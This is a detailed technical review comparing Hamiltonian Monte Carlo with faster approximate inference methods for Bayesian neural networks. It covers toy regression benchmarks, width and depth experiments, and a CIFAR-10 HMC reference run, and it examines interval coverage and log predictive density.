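A regression with one input is small enough for a very long HMC run, and a plot of the result shows where an interval is too narrow. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compares ten faster methods with HMC on two such problems. Later studies rank some of the methods differently, but the paper's main argument, that a method can score well on test data and be far from the posterior, still stands.

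### Two curves and a network of 50 units

In both problems the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them. In the *mismatched* problem the true curve is $0.1x^3$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 80 training inputs lie between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, while the 200 test inputs cover the whole range, including the gap. The true curve is nearly flat across the gap, but the prior also allows curves that swing up or down there, so the posterior is much more uncertain than it needs to be for this curve.

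In the *matched* problem the curve is $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$, which varies about as much as expected under the prior, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Eighty training inputs lie between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6, and only two lie in the middle. The 200 test inputs again cover the whole range.

The network has a single hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and 151 parameters with standard normal priors. Every method uses the true noise level. HMC ran for 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps each, or five million steps in total. Yao and colleagues discarded the first 40,000 iterations and kept every 20th draw from the rest, leaving 500.

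They checked convergence by looking at the path and the autocorrelation of the weights. Comparing the outputs of several chains would have been a better check. However, HMC on networks of this size has some independent support. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) ran it on a network that also had 50 hidden units, with data in two clusters. The result was almost indistinguishable from the posterior of the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as its hidden layer widens, which has an exact formula.

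The ten methods compared with HMC include Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and MFVI, labelled Bayes by Backprop here. Like MFVI, probabilistic backpropagation gives each weight an independent Gaussian, but it fits them by passing approximate means and variances through the network. Black-box α-divergence replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a related measure. The matrix-variate Gaussian, multiplicative normalizing flows and Bayes by Hypernet (in which a second network generates the weights) allow dependence between weights. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) are SG-MCMC methods.

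Yao and colleagues ran every method from 20 random starting points, kept the run with the best log-likelihood on validation data, and used 500 draws for each prediction. For the ensemble, they trained 500 separate networks, far more than most people could for anything larger than a toy problem.

### Coverage in the matched problem

In the table, coverage and average width refer to 95% predictive intervals, and RMSE is the root mean squared error of the average prediction. A 95% interval that accounted only for the noise would be 0.78 wide in the matched problem and 1.96 wide in the mismatched one.

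| Method | Matched: coverage | Matched: width | Matched: RMSE | Matched: log predictive density | Mismatched: width | Mismatched: log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.85 | −1.40 | 3.09 | −0.42 |
| SGHMC | 0.86 | 2.62 | 1.18 | −1.27 | 3.71 | −0.53 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.90 | −6.65 | 2.12 | −0.27 |
| Black-box α-divergence | 0.78 | 6.57 | 1.86 | −5.41 | 3.21 | −0.48 |
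| SGLD | 0.75 | 1.37 | 0.86 | −3.60 | 2.06 | −0.28 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.32 | −12.55 | 2.31 | −0.34 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | 0.64 | 1.47 | 1.70 | −26.69 | 2.45 | −0.34 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.11 | −13.85 | 2.04 | −0.30 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.60 | 1.64 | 1.45 | −5.99 | 2.12 | −0.33 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.46 | 1.67 | 2.33 | −41.12 | 3.24 | −0.45 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.92 | −106.78 | 2.01 | −0.25 |

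HMC's 95% intervals cover 86% of the test cases. Monte Carlo error explains little of the shortfall, because an interpolated 95% interval from 500 independent draws contains 94.6% of the distribution on average. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the middle of the input range, where training data are sparse and a third of the test inputs lie. If HMC covered 95% of the other cases, it covered about 68% of those in the middle.

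The ensemble's coverage is within two points of HMC's, with somewhat narrower intervals. With 200 test cases, the standard error of a coverage figure is about 2.5 points, so this difference is within sampling error. The gap in log predictive density is much larger, at −6.65 for the ensemble against −1.40 for HMC. Coverage counts every miss equally, while log predictive density depends on how far the outcome lies from the prediction. If the draws agree with one another and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, an outcome one unit from the prediction has a log density 12.5 lower than an outcome exactly at the prediction. A handful of large misses in the middle is enough to produce the ensemble's score.

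SGHMC has the same coverage as HMC, but its intervals are 46% wider. Yao and colleagues still judged its predictions the most similar to HMC's, because nearly all the other methods gave intervals that were too narrow where data were sparse.

Narrow intervals only partly explain the lowest coverage figures. Bayes by Backprop's intervals are almost as wide on average as HMC's, 1.67 against 1.79, but they cover only 46% of the cases because its average prediction is far off. A method that fitted the two clusters well and missed every case in the middle would still cover about 63%. Bayes by Backprop and probabilistic backpropagation both cover far less than that, so they must also have missed many cases near the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of nearly all the fits as good there.

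### Why the intervals stay narrow in the gap

For some of these methods the failure in the gap is a mathematical necessity. Foong and colleagues proved it for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kind that Yao and colleagues used. If every weight has an independent Gaussian, and $p$ and $q$ are inputs on opposite sides of zero, then at any input $r$ that is closer to zero than both,

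$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

The gap in the mismatched problem runs from −1 to 1, so the theorem applies directly. If the standard deviation of the network's output is 0.1 at both edges of the gap, it can be at most 0.14 anywhere in between, however wide the true posterior is.

The proof is easiest to follow for dropout that leaves the inputs alone, because the first layer of weights is then fixed. Hidden unit $i$ receives a value $a_i(x)$ that is linear in the input, and passes on $\max(0, a_i(x))$. The output weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ are independent, so their variances add:

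$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of these terms with positive coefficients is also convex, so it cannot bulge upwards between two points. Under dropout, the variance in the gap therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at its two edges. With independent Gaussians, the first-layer weights vary as well, which adds a term and loosens the limit to the sum of the two edge variances. Dependence between weights would add negative terms near the clusters, which would allow a bulge.

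The limit depends only on the family of distributions, so a better optimizer or prior would not remove it. It applies to Bayes by Backprop, probabilistic backpropagation and black-box α-divergence, which all use independent Gaussians. Foong and colleagues also showed that HMC's uncertainty widens between the clusters, so the missing uncertainty comes from the approximation, not the network or its prior.

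A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that independent Gaussians in such a network can produce any continuous mean and variance curves, but in their experiments, fitting them by variational inference often led to similar failures. *Liberty or Depth* (2020), which presents a more favorable view of deep mean-field networks, found that greater depth added some uncertainty in a gap, though not necessarily as much as HMC.

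The theorem does not cover methods that allow dependence between weights, yet these did little better in 2019. Yao and colleagues started some of the variational methods at the average of the HMC draws, but the results hardly changed. They also fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the HMC draws from the mismatched problem. Each weight on its own looked nearly normal, but the predictions from this Gaussian had a very different mean and variance from HMC's. Pairwise correlations apparently do not capture how the weights depend on one another.

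### A better score from a worse approximation

In the mismatched problem, probabilistic backpropagation and HMC have nearly the same average prediction, but only HMC's intervals widen in the gap. The intervals from probabilistic backpropagation have an average width of 2.01, barely more than the noise alone requires, so the method attributes almost no uncertainty to the curve. It still gets a better log predictive density than HMC, −0.25 against −0.42, because the true curve happened to pass through the region where its narrow distribution is concentrated. Six other methods also beat HMC. Yao and colleagues conclude that a high score shows that the predictions match the data well, not that the approximation matches the posterior well.

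The size of probabilistic backpropagation's lead is less trustworthy than its direction, because the test outcomes appear to have had no noise added. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, even the true distribution would score about −0.73 on average, yet all eleven methods score between −0.25 and −0.53. Their RMSEs, between 0.12 and 0.29, are also below the standard deviation of the noise. Missing noise would also explain why every method reached a coverage of 1.00. Noise-free outcomes favour narrow distributions. With noise added, probabilistic backpropagation's score would have fallen by about 0.48 and HMC's by less, because HMC's distribution is wider. Probabilistic backpropagation would probably still have led, by a smaller margin, since its predictive distribution was nearly the true one.

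The same thing happened in one of the paper's classification problems, where two groups of points were easy to separate. All methods were 100% accurate, and several narrower approximations scored slightly better than HMC.

### When the better score should win

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) explains why log predictive density cannot measure how well a method matches the posterior. It estimates, up to a constant, how close the method's predictions are to the distribution that generated the data, not how close they are to the exact Bayesian predictions. The two agree only when the exact Bayesian predictions are close to the true distribution, which takes a correct model and plenty of data.

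In one example from Deshpande and colleagues, the outcome rises with the input at a slope of 1 and the noise grows with the input, but the fitted model is a straight line with constant noise. The exact posterior gives a 95% interval for the slope from 0.63 to 1.07. When they widened a Gaussian approximation step by step, the test score rose because the extra spread in the parameters made up for the missing noise. The version with the best score gave an interval from −0.29 to 1.99. Someone who chose it would predict new outcomes better but could no longer tell whether the outcome rises with the input. Even with the correct likelihood, some widened approximations scored better than the exact posterior when there were ten data points.

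If only predictions matter, there is no general reason to prefer HMC. According to *Predictive variational inference* (2024), the Bayesian prediction is optimal only if both the likelihood and the prior are correct, and then only on average over the posterior. If the model is wrong, more data makes the posterior contract around the best available parameters, so the draws come to agree on a prediction that is still wrong. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) therefore proposes choosing the distribution over the parameters to make the averaged prediction good. According to *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), such distributions predict better than the Bayesian posterior under some regularity conditions. Gaussian priors on network weights are mostly a convenience, so a method that differs from HMC and predicts better may be a real improvement.

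Probabilistic backpropagation won by 0.17 in the mismatched problem because the curve was flat in the gap, which nothing in the training data could have revealed, so its win is not an example of this. On the matched curve the same method covered 32% of the cases and lost to HMC by more than 100. Before preferring a method that disagrees with HMC, one would want it to win on several datasets, and on test inputs like those expected in use, including any from sparse regions. Random test splits rarely provide such inputs. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that MFVI did well on the standard splits of the UCI datasets, a collection of small regression problems, but could fail catastrophically when the test cases came from a gap in the training inputs.

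If the curve itself or the effect of one input matters, the test score is a poor guide, and a well-checked HMC run is the better choice. A bad score is also easier to diagnose with HMC, because if the chains have converged, the fault lies in the prior or the likelihood, and one can change those. In the mismatched problem, a prior that favoured smaller weights would have allowed less variation in the gap. With a fast approximation, a bad score could come from the model or the method, and a good score could come from two errors that cancel. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend judging the choice of model and the quality of the approximation separately. Comparing a method's predictions directly with HMC's tests the approximation, and later work did this for image classifiers.

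### Later comparisons on small regressions

Ries (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Prediction Intervals from Bayesian Neural Networks*, a poster from Sandia National Laboratories, compared 90% prediction intervals on data from a fourth-degree polynomial with noise of standard deviation 1. The comparison included Bayesian neural networks with 5 to 50 hidden units, fitted by Markov chain sampling or variational inference, as well as a Gaussian process and an "oracle". The noise alone requires a 90% interval to be 3.29 wide.

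| Model | Coverage of 90% interval | Width at training points | Width at validation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.83 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian process | 0.94 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Sampled network, 5 units | 0.93 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Sampled network, 10 units | 0.93 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Sampled network, 20 units | 0.93 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Sampled network, 50 units | 0.88 | 3.4 | 10.9 |
| Variational network, 5 units | 0.88 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
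| Variational network, 10 units | 0.91 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Variational network, 20 units | 0.98 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Variational network, 50 units | 1.00 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

The sampled networks look better than the variational ones, and the poster calls their uncertainty accurate. With five units, the variational network has wider intervals and lower coverage than the sampled one. With 50 units, the variational network's intervals are eight times as wide as the noise requires. But Ries measured coverage only on the training points, according to the slides of the same study, *A Gentle Introduction to Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). Between 5 and 20 units, the sampled network's coverage stays at 93% while its interval width at the validation points grows from 4.8 to 7.5. The two widths can't both be right, and coverage at the training points doesn't show which is closer.

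Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, reused both curves from Yao and colleagues' 2019 study and addressed another of its weaknesses, that it had only one training set per problem. They generated 500 per problem and measured *marginal coverage*, which averages over training sets and test cases, and *conditional coverage*, which averages over training sets at one fixed input, such as a point in the gap.

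The repetition mattered because someone with one dataset could easily have concluded that SGLD worked. On a curve without a gap, its marginal coverage was far below the 95% target, but it had a good chance of coming close to the target on any single training set. Outside simulations, people don't have 500 training sets, so Staber and Da Veiga suggest resampling the one available, for example with the bootstrap.

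They used two hidden layers of 50 units (2,651 parameters), slightly different noise on the matched curve, and ten step sizes for nearly every method. With each method's step size chosen to bring coverage closest to 95%, an ensemble of 200 networks reached 94% on the matched curve, SGLD 92%, SGHMC 84% and dropout 62%. These are best cases, because in practice nobody can tune against the true coverage. On the mismatched curve, the ensemble's coverage was 96% at one learning rate and 74% at another, but its average prediction explained 99.7% of the variation in the test outcomes at both, so tuning for accuracy would not have separated them.

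Staber and Da Veiga also measured how far each method's draws were from those of an HMC reference of three chains with 100 retained draws each. Deep ensembles were closest overall, whereas Yao and colleagues had found SGHMC closest. In the hardest problem, with test inputs far outside the training range, a variant of SGLD reached 96% coverage but its predictions were useless, and the ensemble's best coverage was 41%.

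HMC isn't always the best-calibrated method in these comparisons, and in wider networks its intervals can be too narrow. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a sine curve whose noise varied with the input. HMC's 75% intervals covered about 76% of cases, but its 50% intervals covered 68%, so they were too wide. A flexible variational method came closest to the stated levels, and the standard Laplace approximation's intervals were too wide. Rodemann and colleagues attribute HMC's result to limitations of their implementation.

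Bayes by Backprop does not always do as badly as it did in 2019. Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response*, predicted maps of mechanical stress from images of a material's structure. They found that HMC and Bayes by Backprop both gave consistent uncertainty estimates, while dropout's estimates depended strongly on how they set it up.

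The most recent results on real data favour sampling. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares methods on four small regression datasets, using networks of about 700 parameters and 1,000 draws from each chain. Sampling had the best log predictive density on all four. It clearly beat an ensemble of ten networks on two of them (0.04 against −0.51 for concrete strength, 1.95 against 1.56 for building energy use). On the other two, its lead was about as large as the variation between data splits.

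The Laplace approximation and MFVI were far behind, with scores between −1.13 and −0.95 on every dataset. Those scores probably reflect the noise setting more than the posterior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cannot score above −0.92. On the energy data, the two methods' typical errors were only 0.07 and 0.13, so their predictive distributions were about ten times too wide. A better estimate of the noise might have closed much of the gap.

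## Wider and deeper networks: HMC intervals that come out too narrow

The comparisons so far judged faster methods against a long HMC run. That comparison is reliable only if the run has explored the whole posterior, which gets harder as networks grow. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) compared HMC with MFVI on networks of increasing width and depth. HMC had the lower prediction error at every width, but its function intervals were too narrow, and their coverage fell almost to zero on inputs outside the training range.

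### From 61 to 6,001 parameters

The target is the curve $\sin(10x)\,x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, about three waves whose swings grow from almost nothing to nearly 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and there are 500 training points and 100 test points. One set of networks has a single hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units, with 61 to 6,001 parameters (weights and biases). The other has one to six hidden layers of 20 units each, and the deepest has 2,161 parameters. Each network uses either ReLU units or sigmoid units, which map any input to a value between 0 and 1. Sheinkman and Wade tried Gaussian priors and heavier-tailed Student-t priors on the weights and found no systematic difference.

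The HMC sampler was NUTS with 1,000 warm-up steps. An earlier version of the paper, *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), gives the number of draws: 1,000 for the 20-unit network, 2,000 for the wider ones, and 1,000 per layer, up to 4,000, for the deeper ones. This would be plenty if the draws were independent.

Sheinkman and Wade report the prediction error and the coverage of 95% function intervals and predictive intervals. The errors in the depth experiment are between roughly 0.06 and 0.2. Noise alone would produce larger errors, so these are probably measured from the true curve rather than from noisy observations.

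### Where each method did better

MFVI had better coverage than HMC at every width, except for a sigmoid network with 2,000 units and Student-t priors. It also continued to perform well as ReLU networks widened. Sheinkman and Wade judged it the best compromise between accuracy, uncertainty and time. With 20 units, one HMC run took as long as 35 MFVI fits.

Depth favoured MFVI more clearly. Its error and coverage mostly improved with added layers, apart from sharp drops in quality at five layers in some configurations. HMC's predictions got worse with depth for ReLU networks and did not improve for sigmoid ones. Going from one layer to six multiplied HMC's run time by more than 15 with ReLU units and by more than 30 with sigmoid units. Part of this increase came from longer chains, as the six-layer runs had 5,000 iterations including warm-up and the one-layer runs had 2,000. The time per iteration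 therefore rose about six-fold with ReLU units and twelve-fold with sigmoid units, while the number of parameters rose 35-fold.

For the test outside the training range, Sheinkman and Wade trained on 370 points from the middle of the range and tested on the other 130, most of which lay well to the left of the training data. HMC with ReLU units again had a lower error than any MFVI fit. But at 200 units neither method's uncertainty grew as it should have, and HMC's near-zero coverage was the worst result in the study. Each draw of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and continues beyond the data as a straight line unless one of its units switches on or off there, so intervals widen only if the draws differ in slope or in such switches. Sheinkman (2025) includes the same experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, and notes that the HMC uncertainty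 in Foong and colleagues' work did grow away from the data.

Combining ten MFVI fits from different starting points improved accuracy and coverage outside the training range. A simple average of the fits did about as well as stacking, which chooses each fit's weight by how well the combination predicts left-out training points. Sheinkman and Wade conclude that such combinations are competitive with HMC and need much less computation.

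### Why wide sigmoid networks ignored the data

The most complete failure also came from MFVI: with 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units, its predictions went back to the prior, as if there had been no training data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, had proved that this happens in the infinite-width limit for any odd activation function ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$) that does not change too steeply. The sigmoid is odd apart from a constant offset, which the output bias can absorb.

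The argument is simplest with one hidden layer of $M$ units. Write the output as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\phi(z_i(x)),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the value that unit $i$ receives. MFVI maximizes the expected log-likelihood minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, so every departure from the prior has a price. The approximation can always stay at the prior, where the price is zero and the expected log-likelihood hardly depends on the width. Moving away from the prior can gain at most the difference between that fit and a perfect one. The optimal fit therefore never pays more than a fixed amount, however many units there are. With standard normal priors, the price includes half the sum of the squared means of all the weights, so the means have a fixed budget.

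Because the weights are independent, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[w_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_i(x))].$$

If the weights into a unit are centred on zero and $\phi$ is odd, the unit's average output is zero. A unit contributes to the average prediction only if the means of both its incoming and its outgoing weights shift away from zero, and its contribution is roughly the product of the two shifts. Because the fixed budget limits the sum of these products, the factor $1/\sqrt{M}$ shrinks the total to zero as the network widens.

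ReLU units avoid this. A ReLU unit that receives a standard normal value has an average output of 0.4, even though its incoming weights are centred on zero. Shifting the mean of each outgoing weight by $a/\sqrt{M}$ then moves the average prediction by $0.4a$ and adds a total of $a^2/2$ to the KL divergence, at any width. Coker and colleagues give an example in which ReLU networks still underfit.

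In their experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks with more than 1,000 sigmoid-like units had average predictions within about 0.01 of the prior mean. Their theoretical bounds are too loose for ordinary widths, so the theorem does not prove that 1,000 units is enough for collapse with Sheinkman and Wade's 500 points. Still, the failure looks like the one the theorem predicts. The exact posterior does not collapse, and neither did HMC on the same networks. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would avoid the independence assumption, but Sheinkman and Wade estimate that fitting one to the wider networks would take at least a hundred times as long as HMC.

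### How a thousand draws can be few

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC's intervals were narrow because the chain mixed poorly, and a chain that stays in one mode can miss most of the posterior.

In an invented example, a posterior has many equally probable modes. Within each mode, the output at some input has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the centres of the modes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across the whole posterior, the output's standard deviation is then $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}$, or 0.32. A chain that never leaves its first mode gives a 95% interval that reaches 0.2 either side of that mode's centre. On average this interval holds only 35% of the posterior, even after a million draws. Ten independent draws from the whole posterior would give an interval holding nearly 80%.

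The effective sample size of such a chain can still be close to 1,000, because the draws really do cover their own mode well.

If this was what happened, pooling several chains from different starting points should have widened the intervals. An appendix to the earlier version of Sheinkman and Wade's paper tests this on the ReLU network with 20 units. They ran HMC from ten random starting points and combined the results in three ways, including a plain average whose variance includes the disagreement between runs. None considerably improved error or coverage over a single run. They conclude that averaging did not help explore different modes. But it is also possible that the chains agreed because each had sampled the posterior's predictions reasonably well, and that the posterior itself was too narrow. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in the networks with 1,000 or 2,000 units,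 where mixing is probably harder.

### The noise prior as a second suspect

The model itself could make the posterior too narrow. Sheinkman and Wade had the sampler infer the noise level, under a half-normal prior whose variance the thesis gives as $10^{-6}$. This is a standard deviation of 0.001, while the true noise is 250 times larger.

Five hundred observations are not enough to overrule such a prior. Suppose the network has found the true curve, so that the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Up to a constant, the log posterior of the noise level $\sigma$ is

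$$-500\log\sigma \;-\; \frac{500 \times 0.25^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2 \times 0.001^2},$$

which has its maximum at $\sigma \approx 0.073$. The model would therefore treat the data as more than three times as precise as they are. Where the data determine the curve well, the width of a function interval is roughly proportional to the assumed noise. A 95% interval would come out at 29% of its proper width and cover the true curve about 43% of the time, even with a perfect sampler. A network that underestimates the noise will also tend to fit it as if it were part of the curve. Deeper networks can do this more easily, which might be one reason why HMC's error got worse with depth.

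All this assumes that the experiments used the prior as written, and nobody seems to have rerun them with a different one. MFVI had the same prior and still reached better coverage, so the prior alone cannot explain HMC's lower coverage. MFVI's errors may have cancelled, with the spread of its independent weights making up for the missing noise. The prior was also the same at every width, so it does not by itself explain why HMC's coverage got worse in wider networks.

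### Unconverged chains that predict well

Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, were more optimistic about chains that have not converged. They trained tiny classifiers, with 9 to 29 parameters, on four datasets. For each, they ran ten HMC chains of 110,000 iterations and discarded the first 10,000. They computed versions of R-hat and effective sample size that cover all the weights at once. They measured accuracy separately for each chain and averaged the ten results.

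| Dataset | Parameters | R-hat | ESS per chain (of 100,000) | Test accuracy | Accuracy of draws from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin species | 29 | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% | 36% |
| Hawk species | 29 | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98% | 29% |
| Diabetes | 27 | 1.0001 | 718 | 80% | 52% |
| Noisy XOR | 9 | 13.87 | 25,448 | 75% | 48% |

The penguin and hawk chains fail any convergence test but classify nearly every bird correctly. Plots of single weights show that R-hat is high because the chains move between regions that mirror each other around zero. Like networks with swapped hidden units, these mirror images compute almost or exactly the same function, so a chain can miss one without harming its predictions. A chain from a simpler sampler also gave sensible probabilities in two hand-picked cases, 0.996 for a typical red-tailed hawk and 0.53 for one whose measurements resembled those of another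 species.

On noisy XOR, by contrast, the modes were different functions, so missing some of them lowered accuracy. The points form four blocks, and the label is 1 in two diagonally opposite blocks and 0 in the others. The two HMC chains that Papamarkou and colleagues plotted learned different regions, each covering about half of the map, and remained highly uncertain about the rest. HMC's average accuracy was 75%, which is what a classifier would score if it were right on half the map and guessed on the other half. The effective sample size within each chain was still the highest of the four datasets. When Papamarkou and colleagues let ten chains swap positions with one another, accuracy rose to 88%.

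The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Papamarkou and colleagues mostly measured convergence in the weights and scored the predictions by accuracy, which requires only that the correct class gets the highest probability, so a badly overconfident chain could still reach 100%. They also drew their test cases from the same source as their training data. Sheinkman and Wade's HMC runs had good average predictions too, but their intervals had near-zero coverage on inputs outside the training range. The result from Papamarkou and colleagues supports using an unconverged chain to choose between classes, but not to compute a 95% interval.

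### Uncertainty that does not shrink with more data

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, worked out how wide a large network's intervals should be for a model that doesn't require running a chain. The last layer's weights have a Gaussian prior, and all the earlier weights come from a finite list of candidates. For each candidate, the last layer is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression with an exact formula. The posterior predictive distribution is then a mixture of bell curves, one per candidate, each weighted by how well that candidate explains the training data.

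They first drew 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian. With 10 input variables, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably to the prediction. With more input variables, and about as many training points as hidden units, a single candidate often dominated. This dominance could be an artefact, since a finite list may omit better candidates, so they constructed 1,000 candidates that should all explain the training data equally well. These still gave clearly different predictions at new inputs, and the mixture had several peaks. The candidates were not mirror images of one another, so this kind of disagreement matters for predictions.

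Next they increased the number of training points, input variables and hidden units together, in fixed proportion. The variance of the predictive distribution grew. One likely reason is that the number of parameters grows faster than the data. With 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 70 training points, the network has 10,100 parameters, or 144 per training point. Multiplying all three by ten gives 1,430 parameters per training point.

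Fisher and Marzouk conclude that approximations with a single mode are overconfident. A long HMC chain that stays in one mode should be overconfident too, so poor mixing is a plausible cause of Sheinkman and Wade's narrow intervals in the widest networks. But the prior in the second experiment puts all its probability on candidates chosen to fit equally well, which favours disagreement among them. The targets also appear to have been random numbers, which no amount of data makes predictable. With data from a smooth curve, the posterior might well contract.

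### What a doubtful HMC run can still be used for

Sheinkman and Wade's results are good evidence that NUTS with a few thousand draws on these models gives accurate average predictions, but takes a long time to run and produces function intervals too narrow to trust. The results do not show that the exact posterior is overconfident or that MFVI is closer to it, because the sampler, the prior or the noise model could each have lowered the coverage.

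The doubt also affects comparisons that use HMC as the reference. If the reference chain stayed in one mode, a method that describes a single mode will look better than it is. A deep ensemble that found several modes will look too uncertain, although it may be closer to the posterior.

Two checks that take fairly little compute could separate the explanations for Sheinkman and Wade's curve. Rerunning the 20-unit network with a noise prior that allows 0.25 would show how much of the narrowness comes from the model. At 2,000 units, the exact posterior should be close to that of the corresponding Gaussian process, so if HMC's intervals were much narrower than the Gaussian process's at the same fixed noise level, the problem would be in the chain.

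## HMC on a CIFAR-10 image classifier: the cost of 720 draws and how close faster methods come

For networks that classify photographs, the usual HMC reference is a single experiment. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a network with about 270,000 weights until they had 720 draws, and measured how far the predictions of faster methods were from HMC's. They proposed HMC only as the most precise tool for studying what Bayesian neural networks do, not for practical use. Other researchers have since scored their own methods against the same draws, so any flaw in the run also affects those rankings.

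### The network

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network, ResNet-20-FRN, is a standard 20-layer image classifier with a few changes that give it a proper posterior. Ordinary versions use batch normalization, which rescales the values for one image using the other images in the same batch. Each prediction then depends on the rest of the batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product of one factor per image. Filter response normalization (FRN) avoids this by rescaling each image on its own.

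Izmailov and colleagues also left out data augmentation, the random changes to training images that usually improve image classifiers. With augmentation, the same weights would have a different potential energy at each evaluation. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each of their 512 processors could handle exactly 80.

These choices lowered accuracy. With ordinary training, the network classified 83.4% of the test images correctly, while a ResNet-20 reached 91.9% in Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. Missing augmentation and the smaller training set probably explain most of the difference. The HMC draws therefore describe the posterior of a somewhat weakened classifier.

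### Path length

The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance 1/5, or a standard deviation $\alpha$ of 0.447. Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each HMC path to

$$\tau = \frac{\pi\alpha}{2}$$

The rule comes from the case in which the posterior is the same Gaussian as the prior. Each weight then swings back and forth like a pendulum with period $2\pi\alpha$, and after time $t$ it has moved from $w_0$ to

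$$w(t) = w_0\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, r_0 \sin(t/\alpha),$$

where $r_0$ is its starting momentum. At $t = \pi\alpha/2$, a quarter of the period, the cosine is zero and the sine is one. The new weight is $\alpha r_0$, which doesn't depend on the old weight at all. Because $r_0$ is a fresh standard normal number, every path ends in an independent draw.

A real posterior also contains the likelihood, so this holds only approximately. The argument for using the rule anyway is that a large network has many weights that the data hardly constrain. In the HMC draws, most weights had a standard deviation close to the prior's, and only a few had a much larger one. Longer paths also gave better accuracy and log predictive density in a separate test.

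With a step size of 0.00001, a path of length 0.702 takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. That is 69 times the most Stan allows by default, and earlier HMC studies of neural networks had generally used 100 steps or fewer. The same rule gave 24,836 steps for a second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative and used a prior variance of 1/40.

### The price of a draw

Each leapfrog step needs the gradient over all the training images, which is one pass through the data, or *epoch*. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 iterations of each and kept the next 240. The total is

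$$3 \times (50 + 240) \times 70{,}248 \approx 61 \text{ million epochs.}$$

The 150 discarded iterations took 10.5 million epochs. Ordinary training of the same network took 500 epochs, so a single draw takes as many epochs as training 140 networks, and the whole run takes as many as training 122,000.

One draw took about an hour on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors, which works out to about 20 full gradients per second. At that speed, three chains run in parallel would take 12 days.

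HMC can't easily avoid computing gradients on the full dataset. Ordinary training at a batch size of 80 makes 512 updates in the time HMC takes for one leapfrog step, but each update follows a noisy gradient. In HMC, that noise would push the simulated trajectory off course and change its total energy, so the algorithm would reject most long trajectories. The accept-or-reject step also compares energies that depend on every training example, which is why SG-MCMC methods usually skip it.

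The step size is the other reason HMC takes so much compute here. To see how large it could be, Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes. They accepted every proposal but recorded the probability with which HMC would normally have accepted it.

| Step size | Leapfrog steps per path | Average acceptance probability | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
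| 0.00005 | 14,050 | 46.3% | −0.341 |
| 0.0001 | 7,025 | 22.2% | −0.341 |
| 0.0005 | 1,405 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

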